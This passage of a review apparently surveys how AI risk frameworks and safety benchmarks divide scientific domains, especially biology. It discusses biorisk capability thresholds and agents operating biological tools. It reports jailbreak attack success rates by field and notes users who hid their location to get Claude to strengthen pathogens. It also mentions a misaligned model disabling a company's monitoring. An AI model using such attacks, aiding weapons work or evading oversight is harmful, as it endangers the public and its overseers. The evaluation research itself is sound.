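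The report analyses only a small part of this grid, in which one to five people acting alone cause an epidemic. For that scenario, Righetti proposes three capability thresholds:

- **Virus Discovery:** AI helps identify pathogens that could cause an epidemic.
- **AI Lab Coach:** AI teaches the specialised laboratory skills needed to make a virus.
- **AI Ops Coach:** AI helps plan and carry out an attack, including avoiding detection.

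AI would count as a Lab Coach if a randomised trial found that it enabled an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza.

Righetti estimates the effect of crossing a threshold by multiplying six quantities, including how many people have the skills, how many would try, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic and how many people would die. If AI crossed the Lab Coach and Ops Coach thresholds and nobody added safeguards, the yearly probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 a year to 14,000. If AI also crossed the Virus Discovery threshold, expected deaths would rise to 50,000 a year. Six subject experts and five highly rated forecasters gave somewhat lower estimates, including 8,000 deaths a year if AI crossed the first two thresholds.

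These numbers are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the 14,000 deaths runs from 1,200 to 305,000. But the model shows why it helps to separate the stages. If AI doubled an attacker's chances at each of two independent steps, it would quadruple the chance of completing both, and a test of either step alone would not reveal this.

Other schemes, including BioVeil MATRIX, follow the stages more closely. In *Anticipating Biological Risk*, Batalis of CSET maps the process that leads to harm in deliberate and accidental events, and looks for points where policy could interrupt it. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) has a chapter on prevention with separate parts on general-purpose models, biological data, biological AI tools and the synthesis of genetic material, each of which gives a government a different place to intervene.

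RAND's latest framework, *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Berke, Haydon and colleagues, 2026), connects such divisions to specific decisions. Its "if-then" approach pairs a hazardous capability with a risk threshold and a policy response. To take an invented example, if a type of tool began to predict reliably which animals a virus could infect, its developers might have to check who was using it. The framework, published in December, also includes steps that policymakers can take before a capability arrives.

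Berke and colleagues argue that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in these tools. Company thresholds apply mainly to general-purpose models, so they leave much of this gap open. Specialists at a workshop described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* supported the idea of such a mechanism, favouring concrete triggers with responses agreed in advance over broad hypothetical scenarios.

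### Can agents choose and operate biological tools?

A division between novices and experts matters less if an agent can supply the expertise novices lack. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents based on seven leading language models, four closed and three open-weight.

The RAND team wrote 61 questions for the part on choosing tools. Thirty-two asked which tool performs a particular function, such as generating a protein structure, and 29 described a biological project with some degree of risk. Each question had a multiple-choice and an open-ended version, and every model answered each version three times, for a total of 366 answers per model. The agents could search the web, and the multiple-choice version offered 53 tools.

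Six of the seven models scored above 80% on the multiple-choice questions about functions. Random guessing would score about 2% on a question with one correct answer. All the models did worse on the project questions. Refusals and content filters explain part of the drop, but the models also made more mistakes when they did answer. The project questions were also different and may have been harder, so the drop does not measure the effect of context alone.

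Lee and colleagues then had the agents operate two tools, one that predicts which mutations help a virus escape antibodies and one that designs proteins. The agents had to navigate the software, prepare the right data and complete a basic exercise. In the antibody exercise, each agent had ten attempts per version of the task, and an answer counted only if it came within 0.01 of the correct score. The agents that agreed to attempt it could generally do it, but not every time. Their failures often came from a single slip that a careful human user might have caught. Giving them more biological information did not reliably help.

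This is a clear advance on an earlier OpenAI test cited in the study, in which the best model succeeded in 10% of attempts at a task with a protein-structure tool, although the tasks were different. All seven models date from the first four months of 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since. But the team did no laboratory work and did not check whether the designed proteins would function. The results show that agents can get a novice started with specialised tools, but not that the novice could make anything dangerous.

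### Ready-made categories from older research rules

Biologists had been classifying risky research for years before language models became capable enough to cause concern. In 2004, a US National Research Council committee listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as making a pathogen easier to transmit. A 2012 federal policy combined seven similar effects with a list of 15 pathogens and toxins, so an institution could check a project against 105 combinations of effect and agent (7 × 15).

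The current rules are in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). They replace a 2024 policy and the 2012, 2014 and 2017 rules whose oversight it had absorbed. The new policy again names seven outcomes:

- more harmful effects
- weaker immunity or less effective vaccines
- resistance to treatment, or evasion of detection
- greater stability or easier spread
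- a change in the hosts or tissues that an agent can infect
- greater susceptibility among hosts
- the return of an eradicated or extinct agent

Research that seeks one of these outcomes, or runs a substantial risk of it, loses federal funding if the consequences for society could be serious. Research that might produce one needs an independent review first. The policy no longer relies on a list of agents, which makes it better suited to risks from AI, because a newly designed pathogen would not be on any list.

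The outcomes also correspond closely to what biological AI tools do. The antibody tool in RAND's study fits the outcome about immunity. RAND was concerned that someone could use the protein design tool to disguise a dangerous sequence from companies that screen DNA orders, which resembles evasion of detection. Researchers could therefore take many of their categories for hazardous AI capabilities from existing policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the 2025 executive order behind the new rules used outcomes similar to those in earlier policies.

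The White House's 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences applies only indirectly to AI. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person "of concern" is involved. Otherwise, the restrictions begin when someone proposes to create the agent in a laboratory. For AI in biology, the White House science office will instead convene a monitoring group, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

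The administration dated the policy 20 July 2026 but released it on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Funding agencies had 120 days to issue guidance on oversight, and institutions have 180 days to set up review bodies. A 2025 suspension of potentially dangerous federally funded research stays in force until agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists.

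### What other fields have instead

Chemistry and nuclear science have plenty of categories of their own, but these mostly sort materials and equipment.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, places chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons and their close precursors, which have little or no other use. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry produces in large quantities. The treaty also prohibits any other toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon. The Australia Group, an informal group of governments, coordinates export controls on precursors and equipment.

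Nuclear controls focus on fissile material, which is scarce and relatively easy to guard. An international convention divides it into three categories by type and quantity. US law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment somebody produces it. For radiological hazards, the International Atomic Energy Agency ranks radioactive sources in five categories by how dangerous they are.

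| Field | Existing categories | What they sort | Finer categories for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Seven research outcomes | Effects of research | Tools, attackers, stages and capabilities |
| Chemistry | Three treaty schedules and export lists | Substances and equipment | Few, often shared with biology |
| Nuclear | Three categories of material, export lists and secrecy rules | Material, equipment and information | None in the main frameworks |
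| Radiological | Five categories of source | Radioactive sources | None in the main frameworks |
| Explosives | Six divisions for transport | How a product explodes or burns | None in the main frameworks |
| Materials and physics | Export lists, for example for special materials and lasers | Products and technology | None in the main frameworks |

Little public work seems to divide AI risk in the lower four rows the way RAND and GovAI have divided biology. Unpublished work may exist, since governments would probably classify a detailed study of how AI could help a nuclear weapons programme, and companies may keep their own tests private.

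Lists of substances are hard to apply to AI models. A customs officer can check a shipment against a schedule, but when a model proposes a new toxic molecule, there is no shipment to check, and the molecule may not be listed. In 2022, researchers easily repurposed a drug-discovery model to generate dangerous chemicals, according to a paper in the Federation of American Scientists report. Chemistry therefore has dual-use design tools too, but apparently no public index rates them as RAND's does for biology.

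### How well the explanations hold up

The usual argument for putting biology first is that an infection can spread by itself. The harm from a chemical attack depends largely on how much of the chemical the attacker releases and how many people are nearby. If every infected person infects two others, a single case leads to 2,047 cases in total after ten rounds. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or change their behaviour, but a small group could still cause harm far out of proportion to its resources.

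The potential to cause an epidemic is a good reason to give some pathogens priority, but it does not fully explain why biology is divided so finely. Toxins do not spread between people, and in practice neither does anthrax, yet both count as biological risks. Nuclear weapons could kill as many people as an epidemic, but the main AI frameworks do not subdivide nuclear risk.

The openness of biological data helps explain why risk taxonomies divide biology more finely than nuclear science. The genetic sequences of some lethal pathogens are public, and so is a database of more than 200 million protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold. Developers can train biological tools on public data, and outsiders can test many of the results. In the nuclear field, secrecy and the need for fissile material leave less for AI to add and less for independent researchers to study. Openness explains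 the gap between biology and chemistry less well, because much chemical data is also public.

Existing institutions influenced the form of the categories more than their number. Chemistry arguably has the stronger international institutions, since the Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate and the Biological Weapons Convention has none. But biology had rules about the effects of research, and committees used to applying them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has had guidelines for genetic engineering for nearly 50 years, and its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a replacement that would cover all biological hazards. Researchers who wanted to classify AI capabilities in biology therefore already had terms to use and an audience for their work.

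Funding made the work possible. The philanthropy Coefficient Giving helped fund RAND's study of agents and recommended one of the grants behind its if-then framework. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, paid for the Federation of American Scientists' meeting and report. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings, and nothing in the studies suggests otherwise. Still, somebody has to pay specialists to write 61 questions or rate 57 tools, so a field without such funders will have fewer categories even if its risks are similar. Attention can also sustain itself, because detailed categories lead to more tests, and the results justify further funding.

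None of these explanations is enough alone. The openness of biology and the secrecy of nuclear science probably explain most of the difference in detail between those two fields. The ability of pathogens to spread is the best reason to give biology higher priority than chemistry, but it doesn't justify covering chemistry in so little detail.

### Can pandemic viruses stand in for other threats?

In the *Time* article *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that AI safety work focuses too much on one scenario, a lone terrorist who makes a pandemic virus. They consider this scenario a poor proxy for other threats because chemical weapons, improvised explosives and biological agents that do not spread all require different technical steps. A model could therefore do badly on a virology test and still help someone plan a chemical attack.

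Hersman and Nelson also apply their criticism to biology, where they say the focus on individuals leaves states and terrorist groups under-examined. They complain that some companies publish tests on pandemics without detailing whether the same models could help with chemical or explosive attacks. They partly blame a lack of classified information for companies' retreat from some safety commitments, and want governments and companies to share what they know through formal partnerships.

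In a report published before the *Time* article, Righetti argued for starting with pandemics, partly because epidemics are more likely than most other threats to kill over 100,000 people. Lone attackers were chosen because they have the most to gain from a capable AI assistant. They are among the least likely to succeed today, whereas a state weapons programme already employs experts.

These are good reasons for deciding what to test first, but a virology test is still not informative about explosives. Righetti also says that anthrax and state programmes need separate analysis. Hersman and Nelson are therefore right on the narrower question of proxies, and a developer that claims to have assessed all CBRN risks should have evidence for each field.

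They also suggest, more speculatively, that someone who explores a chemical attack with AI today may be rehearsing for a biological one, so ignoring smaller threats would mean missing early warnings. They give no example. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo worked in both fields, but its attempts to use biological weapons failed before its sarin attacks killed people. That history supports watching for the same people across fields, but not the idea that they progress from chemistry to biology.

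### Does the evidence support the focus on biology?

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) ask whether biology deserves so much attention. They reviewed the public evidence on whether language models help people plan attacks and whether specialised tools help them create harmful agents. They concluded that the models and tools then available posed no immediate risk, and that many studies were speculative or did not fully explain their methods.

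Peppin and colleagues found four main studies of language models. One involved at most 12 students and did not compare AI with an ordinary internet search. A RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100 did make that comparison, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from AI. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not fully report its methods or whether the result was statistically significant. Peppin and colleagues also stress that getting information is only an early step towards an attack, because an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. They knew of no study connecting better information to success at the later stages.

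A result that is not significant can still hide a real effect, especially in a small study. Suppose 10% of novices could complete a task without AI and 20% could with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need roughly this many people in each group:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

That is almost 400 people in total, several times as many as in any of these studies. Peppin and colleagues acknowledge the small samples and do not rule out risks from future models.

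The age of the evidence is a bigger weakness. The studies tested models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. A participant at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting pointed out that the research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and used models from 2022. Since then, models have outscored virologists on questions about laboratory problems, and RAND's agents have operated specialised tools. There is also some evidence of attempted misuse. According to *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026), Anthropic has made public five cases of people who concealed which country they were in and tried to get Claude to help make pathogens or toxins more potent.

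This newer evidence weakens the review's conclusion about information and planning, but has less bearing on its point about the rest of the chain, because someone who asks a model for help still has to make the weapon. Steph Guerra, one of the RAND researchers who tested the agents, said in August that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

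In their review, Peppin and colleagues recommend that researchers keep studying AI's biological risks, examine every stage between an idea and a release, pay more attention to models built for biology than to general-purpose ones, and describe each threat more precisely. Following that advice would divide biology even more finely.

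## What counts as a domain-specific risk?

Most lists of dangerous sciences do not explain what ties a risk to a science. Papers often call such risks *domain-specific*, but they use at least five different tests for which risks qualify, and rarely state which one. The tests concern what subject the knowledge belongs to, how the harm happens, where people use the system, whether specialists are needed, and whether AI adds anything to what people in the field could already do.

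### Subject and way of harm

Under the subject test, a risk belongs to the science whose knowledge it depends on. Benchmarks tend to use this test because every question has a subject. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark for scientific misuse, covers 12 disciplines. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes the worrying capability in chemistry as expert-level knowledge of synthesis, toxicology and the handling of hazardous materials, and measures it with chemistry questions.

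The subject test suits misuse, because an attacker may lack knowledge of the subject. It works much less well for accidents, which often happen when an agent knows too little. A model that failed every chemistry question would look safe on a test of dangerous knowledge, but it could be the worst choice to run a reactor.

The harm test classifies risks by what happens to the victim, such as poisoning, infection, radiation exposure or a blow. Tang and colleagues' category for physical (mechanical) risks is based on this test. The test follows the boundaries between sciences only loosely, because chemistry alone can cause several kinds of harm. *PREVENT* notes that a spill in an automated chemistry laboratory can lead to toxic exposure, a fire or an explosion. A labelling standard mentioned in *ForesightSafety Bench* scores each chemical from 0 to 4 separately for health, flammability and reactivity.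 The same harm can also have different sources. A burn, for example, can come from a chemical, an electrical fault or a hot machine.

### Place of use and the "Responsible AI Divides" definition

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) defines "domain-specific risks" as those that arise when people deploy AI in "safety-critical domains" such as nuclear power, driving and biochemistry. The paper compares 3,555 papers from two research communities, AI safety and AI ethics, and sorts the risks that each discusses, with domain-specific risks as a category in the scheme for AI safety.

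This test classifies a risk by where it arises. The three examples are a science, an activity and an industry, and in each of them a mistake can kill people. Nuclear power is a separate concern from nuclear weapons because the harm would come from an accident at a plant, not from an attack.

The category contains four finer codes, which do not all fit the definition:

| Code | Times assigned |
|---|---|
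| Use of AI in robots, vehicles and other physical systems | 154 |
| New or more effective cyberattacks | 40 |
| Design of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | 21 |
| Political destabilisation and AI-assisted coups | 20 |

Only the code for physical systems is clearly about where people deploy AI. Someone who asks a chatbot to help design a weapon is not deploying AI in a biochemistry laboratory or a nuclear plant, and cyberattacks and coups do not belong to a natural science. The codes for weapons, cyberattacks and coups account for 81 of the 235 assignments, about a third, so much of the category seems to depend on the subject of the risk or the scale of the harm.

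The same paper has a separate scheme for AI ethics, which has no domain-specific category and puts cyberattacks under malicious use. The safety scheme puts false statements by a model and accidental breaches of privacy under "lack of monitoring", so a model's false claim about a drug would not count as domain-specific, even in a hospital.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh wanted to find problems that the two communities share, not to settle what belongs to a science, so it would be unfair to expect a precise boundary. One of them assigned each paper up to three codes based on its title and abstract, and they did not compare the results with an independent coder's. The counts measure what researchers write about, not how often people are harmed.

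There is a good argument for considering where an AI system is used. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on AI openness and safety, argues that nobody can assure the safety of an AI system without considering its intended use. The harms that people accept in education, for example, differ greatly from those they accept in healthcare. But a general-purpose model can be used in many domains, and its developer may not know whether the next user is a schoolteacher or a toxicologist.

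### Expertise and added risk

A risk is domain-specific under the expertise test if it takes a specialist to judge or prevent the harm. *SciHazard* reports that people who label the harmfulness of scientific answers typically need a PhD. Their time is so expensive that they could not label every answer from every model.

Cheaper alternatives to expert judges may not be good enough. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that non-specialists cannot reliably tell whether health advice is clinically appropriate. In its experiments, a leading AI model not calibrated to expert judgement agreed with experts much less than a calibrated judge did, and better prompts did not close the gap. Two models can also agree with each other when both are wrong.

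*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points to substantial disagreement among biosecurity experts about how much risk AI adds. The result of the expertise test also depends on the tools available. If software could judge toxicity as well as a toxicologist, the risk from a toxic chemical would no longer count as domain-specific under this test, even though the chemical would be just as poisonous.

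The added-risk test compares what people can do with AI and without it. OpenAI uses a version of this test when it decides which capabilities to track. A harm counts as "net new" if existing tools could not bring it about at the same scale, by the same kind of attacker or for the same cost. Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring the difference as a ratio:

U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without AI)

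People in the comparison group may still use search engines and other ordinary tools. If 10% of them complete a task and 30% of the people with AI complete it, U is 3. If nobody can do the task without AI but somebody can with it, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that calls for the closest scrutiny.

They also want a third group, in which the model works alone. This shows whether people and the model achieve more together than either does separately:

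S = (performance of people with AI) / (the better of people alone and AI alone)

If the model alone also succeeds 30% of the time in the example, S is 1. The improvement could then come entirely from the model, with the person just passing on its answers.

A ratio can be misleading when fields have different starting points. If AI raises success from 1% to 5% in one field and from 40% to 80% in another, the ratio U is 5 in the first and 2 in the second. But the second field has 40 additional successes per 100 attempts, compared with 4 in the first. Vaccaro and colleagues give U ≥ 5 as an example of the smallest effect a study might be designed to detect. Such a study could miss the second field's larger absolute increase.

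The added-risk test measures *marginal risk*, the part of the risk that AI contributes. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* contrasts this with absolute risk, the total. For example, a nuclear weapon could do enormous harm, but a chatbot may add little to anyone's chance of building one.

The answer also depends on who uses the tools and when. In *AI and Biorisk*, Batalis examined the tools available in autumn 2023 and concluded that experienced scientists did not need AI to produce known pathogens, though specialised tools might help them design new ones. It was unclear whether chatbots gave novices any advantage over an internet search, and Batalis thought novices were unlikely to operate specialised biological tools successfully. RAND's 2026 tests of AI agents have weakened that last conclusion.

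### Four cases

Applying the tests to the same four cases shows how much their results differ. In the first, a general-purpose model helps to write a chemistry paper and invents an experimental result. In the second, a chatbot helps someone at home with a toxic agent. In the third, a laboratory robot strikes and injures a technician without spilling anything. In the fourth, a model trained on hospital records for research reveals a patient's diagnosis.

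| Test | Invented result | Help with a toxic agent | Robot injury | Patient data leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Yes, chemistry | Yes, chemistry | No | Yes, medicine |
| Way of harm | No | Yes, poisoning | Yes, impact | No |
| Place of use | No | No | Yes, laboratory | Yes, medical research |
| Expertise | Yes, a chemist | Yes, a toxicologist | Yes, a robotics engineer | No, general privacy skills |
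| Added risk | No, much the same in every field | Depends on the user and model | Unclear, since ordinary robots also injure people | No, much the same in every sector |

No case clearly passes all five tests. The subject and place tests give opposite results in three of the four cases and agree only on the patient data. Even that agreement is debatable, because a research model that isn't used to treat anyone might not count as "safety-critical".

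Help with a toxic agent fails the place test because the user could be anywhere, even though most people would probably call it the most domain-specific of the four. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's definition has the same problem with weapons.

Tests that all classify a risk as domain-specific can also assign it to different domains. For the robot injury, the harm test points to mechanics, the place test to a chemistry laboratory and the expertise test to robotics. A database that recorded only that the risk was domain-specific would not help anyone decide which specialists to contact.

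Small changes to a case can change the answers. If the invented result in the first case were a false toxicity figure and a reader relied on it, someone could be poisoned, so the case would pass the harm test.

The MIT repository has no category for scientific fields, so it needs no definition of a domain-specific risk. Under Slattery and colleagues' definitions, the four cases would go into four different risk areas: misinformation, malicious use, system failures, and privacy and security. If the chemist deliberately used AI to cheat, the invented result would fit better under fraud, which is part of malicious use.

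### General failures with local consequences

Many of these cases look like ordinary failures that happen to occur in a science. A model makes an error, somebody misuses it, or nobody checks its work. On this view, the field determines only how serious the consequences are.

In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) distinguish three ways an AI agent can fail: it performs badly, an outsider manipulates it, or one of its tools malfunctions. They separately list nine categories of hazard, which gives 27 combinations of failure and hazard. Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats share one hazard category with crimes such as fraud and smuggling. They describe the distinction between failures and hazards as an aid to finding risks, not a rigid taxonomy.

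*DriveSafe* (2026), a taxonomy for AI driving assistants, also separates where a risk occurs from how the model fails. This lets its users see when the same weakness recurs in different driving situations.

Invented citations are good evidence for the general view. Ansari's *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analysed 100 of them in 53 papers that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. Two-thirds of the citations were completely fabricated, and most of the others mixed real and false details. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) notes that other researchers have found invented citations in a range of scientific and technical disciplines, and mentions a legal brief that cited non-existent cases.

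Ansari recommends that conferences check citations automatically when authors submit papers. The same software would work for chemistry or history. Looking up each reference would have caught most of the citation errors that subject experts missed.

This evidence applies less well to invented results. No database can confirm the yield a paper reports for a previously unpublished reaction. A chemist may have to judge whether the figure is plausible, inspect the original data or repeat the experiment. The error may have the same cause as an invented citation, but detecting it takes knowledge of the field.

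Only some failures of laboratory robots are domain-specific. LabRobFail (2026), a benchmark for robots in chemistry laboratories, has five categories of failure: perception, grasping, motion, logic and safety. The first four could also happen in a warehouse. A safety failure is a breach of laboratory protocol, as when a robot doesn't insert a glass rod properly into a beaker and so stirs the contents too little. Anyone could see that the rod was crooked, but understanding why that matters may require knowledge of laboratory work.

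### When the field changes the safeguard

The opposing view is that the field affects how harm happens and what prevents it, as well as how severe it is. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes that safety can mean controlled movement in robotics but reliable conclusions in healthcare.

*Safe-SDL* applies a similar argument to laboratories. Traditional safety rules rely on a person to notice trouble and intervene. When an agent takes over, its designers have to build in the unwritten knowledge that experienced researchers use. Automation in any field can remove the person, but the knowledge that has to be replaced differs between a chemistry laboratory and a biology one.

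Biology also has physical steps where somebody can intervene. Batalis notes that a biological design on a computer cannot cause physical harm until somebody produces it, so companies that make DNA can screen orders. A cyberattack has no equivalent step, because the finished code can be used directly.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has elements of both views. At its High level, the company requires the same standard of security controls for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It also requires protection against malicious users for biological and chemical capabilities and for cybersecurity. Only for cybersecurity does it require safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale use inside the company. Strong hacking skills, unlike knowledge of toxicology, might let a model disable the company's own monitoring.

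A simple formula helps to separate the two views. Let p be the probability of a failure, e the share of failures that a safeguard stops, and s the severity of each remaining failure. The expected harm is

R = p(1 − e)s

For a general failure, only s changes much from one field to another, while for a field-specific failure p and e change too. If a speed limit on robot arms prevents 80% of serious blows in both warehouses and laboratories, the safeguard is general, even if laboratory accidents do more damage. A filter that recognises listed toxic chemicals might stop 80% of requests about them but almost no requests about pathogens, so it would have to change with the field.

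By this standard, the patient data leak is the clearest example of a general failure. Limiting access and removing personal details from training data would protect a bank's customers as well as a hospital's patients. Khoo and colleagues classify exposure of personal information under data security in every sector. The consequences still differ, because a leaked diagnosis cannot be replaced the way a bank replaces a stolen card number.

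Help with a toxic agent is the clearest case for the field-specific view, because someone needs to know which requests are dangerous, which materials are hard to obtain and where a supplier could intervene. Khoo and colleagues' general failure modes also fit this case poorly. If an AI agent helps a malicious user without being tricked, its help counts as manipulation only if its designers intended it to refuse.

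A robot injury is mainly a general failure if the arm just hits someone, but it becomes more field-specific when chemicals or laboratory protocols are involved. When a model invents a result, the cause is general, but the best way to check the result depends on what the model invented.

### Choosing a test for the purpose

The expertise test is the right one for assigning experts, but it should separate judging a harm from preventing it. A doctor can assess the technician's injury, while a robotics engineer is better placed to prevent another. The place test would wrongly point to a chemist. Some testing does not need specialists, and *Reality Check* (2025) recommends using members of the public alongside expert red teams because the public may find uses that experts did not expect. Where specialists are scarce, they could label a sample of answers, which developers could use to calibrate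 an AI judge.

The place test works best in rules for people who operate AI systems, because an inspector can visit a laboratory, see whether robots and people share a space, and check the ventilation. Rules for developers of general-purpose models need the added-risk test, since developers cannot know where every customer will use a model. A rule based only on place might not cover the chatbot user at home.

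An evaluation needs a subject test to help its designers choose questions and recruit people to write them, and an added-risk test to help them interpret the scores. A high score in chemistry is less worrying if a search engine would help the user just as much. Vaccaro and colleagues want studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm.

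They also recommend safe substitute tasks, since asking volunteers to make a weapon would be unethical. For example, they would accept a substitute that explains more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks. That is a fairly low threshold, because up to three-quarters of the variation could remain unexplained, and the real task may differ from the substitutes in important ways.

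The harm and place tests are the most practical for counting incidents, provided that coders record them as separate facets. Coders can usually learn from an ordinary news report that someone was poisoned in a laboratory, but they can seldom tell from it whether the poisoning would have happened without AI.

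## Do safety tests find real differences between fields?

Safety benchmarks usually sort their questions by subject and report a score for each subject, so they are the main evidence on whether models behave more safely in some sciences than in others. The scores differ, in one benchmark by nearly 50 percentage points between pharmacy and chemistry. But much of that gap probably comes from differences between the questions, and a score often depends more on the model and the software around it than on the field.

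### From a category to a score

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) built *SoSBench*, a benchmark with 500 requests in each of six fields, from laws and official standards. Specialists picked out the items that these laws and standards treat as hazardous, and the team combined them with templates for harmful requests. A language model wrote more variations, and three small models with weak safeguards tried to answer them. The team generally left out requests that drew no harmful answer from any of the three.

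To test a model, researchers submit every request and have a second model, the *judge*, label each response as harmful or not. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of requests that produce a harmful response:

ASR = harmful responses / requests submitted

A model that responds harmfully to 20 of 100 requests has an attack success rate (ASR) of 20%. Many papers use the term even when the requests aren't designed to get around a model's safeguards. Jiang and colleagues call their version a policy violation rate. Their judge, GPT-5, matched human labels on 85% of a sample.

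Other benchmarks test knowledge. WMDP, from 2024, consists of multiple-choice questions about subjects related to weapons and cyberattacks, and researchers treat a high score as a warning sign. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* introduces LabSafety Bench, which tests how well models spot laboratory hazards and predict their consequences, so a high score is good.

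Knowledge scores are hard to compare between fields. *SciTrust 2.0* (2025) found that nearly all the models it tested scored higher on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions than on its cybersecurity questions. The models may know more about biology and chemistry, or those questions may be easier.

### How the lists of fields grew

*Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (2026) argues that general safety benchmarks suit science poorly because they cover few of its particular threats. Researchers have responded with benchmarks that cover more and more fields:

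| Benchmark | Year | Fields | Questions | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 2024 | 3 | 3,668 | Hazardous knowledge |
| SciSafeEval | 2024 | 4 | 31,840 | Refusals |
| SoSBench | 2025 | 6 | 3,000 | Harmful responses |
| SafeScientist | 2025 | 6 | 240 | Safety of open-ended answers |
| SafeSci | 2026 | 7 | About 250,000 | Accuracy on questions with checkable answers |
| SciHazard | 2026 | 12 | 3,000 | Refusals, severity and content of answers |

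The two benchmarks from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. WMDP covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, three concerns its designers took from the 2023 US executive order on AI. SciSafeEval covers biology, chemistry, medicine and physics, but not cybersecurity. Jiang and colleagues object that many of its tasks pose little danger because they involve looking up or classifying information.

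SoSBench covers chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. Jiang and colleagues chose high-risk fields that are already regulated, and they acknowledge that other sciences carry risks too. SafeScientist has open-ended questions written by an AI research system. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed *SafeSci* to cover more kinds of risk and rely less on subjective judgement. The project also includes 1.5 million training examples, which is why some comparisons give its size as 1.75 million.

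*SciHazard* has the longest list of fields, with twelve. For seven of them, including chemistry, medicine and agricultural science, it uses 1,548 substances controlled under international and national rules. The other five are computer science, psychology, sociology, economics and law, where harm comes from exploiting rules, information or institutions. For these it uses scenarios drawn from sources such as cyberattack reports and studies of financial crises. But a question about evading a financial regulator has little in common with one about a pathogen, and many other taxonomies would class the regulator question as fraud.

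The same label can also mean different things in different benchmarks. SoSBench bases its physics category on rules for transporting radioactive material and a US law on weapons of mass destruction, so the category is close to what CBRN frameworks call radiological and nuclear. Another benchmark, *ForesightSafety Bench*, adds physics questions on mechanics, optics and electromagnetism, so the two benchmarks' physics scores may have little to do with each other.

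### ForesightSafety Bench and its results by field

*ForesightSafety Bench*, published in February 2026 by a team in Beijing, has three layers. Fundamental safety covers familiar problems such as privacy and hate speech, along with failures of AI agents. Extended safety covers newer concerns, including robots, catastrophic risks and AI in science. Industrial safety covers eight sectors, one of which is "Education and Research".

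Research therefore appears in two places. The paper discusses the hazards of AI in science by type of problem, but it divides its science questions by subject, and most of them concern dangerous knowledge. Fabricated data and ghostwritten papers come under Education and Research. A chemist's request for a model to invent a result would fall into a different layer from a request for help with a toxic substance.

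Scores for the Education and Research sector differ greatly from those for science. Without an attack, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of 0% in Education and Research but about 25% in science. None of the 18 models tested on Education and Research exceeded 10%. A developer who looked only at the sector score might conclude that a model was safe for researchers to use.

The paper gives science results for 13 models, first with plain requests and then with five publicly known attacks. The table shows the average for each field:

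| Field | Where the questions came from | Average ASR, plain requests | Average ASR, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | SoSBench only | 59% | 26% |
| Psychology | SoSBench only | 24% | 22% |
| Physics | SoSBench and new questions | 24% | 23% |
| Medicine | SoSBench only | 22% | 22% |
| Biology | SoSBench and new questions | 18% | 24% |
| Geography | New questions only | 15% | 28% |
| Chemistry | SoSBench and new questions | 12% | 21% |

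With plain requests, every model scored between 51% and 63% in pharmacy, and 11 of the 13 scored between 9% and 12% in chemistry. Under attack, the gap between the pharmacy and chemistry averages shrank from 47 points to about 6, and geography became the worst field.

Attack success rates varied much more between models than between fields, so knowing the model would help far more in predicting a result than knowing the field. Averaged across the sciences, the rate was 1.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 55% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

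### Is pharmacy really different?

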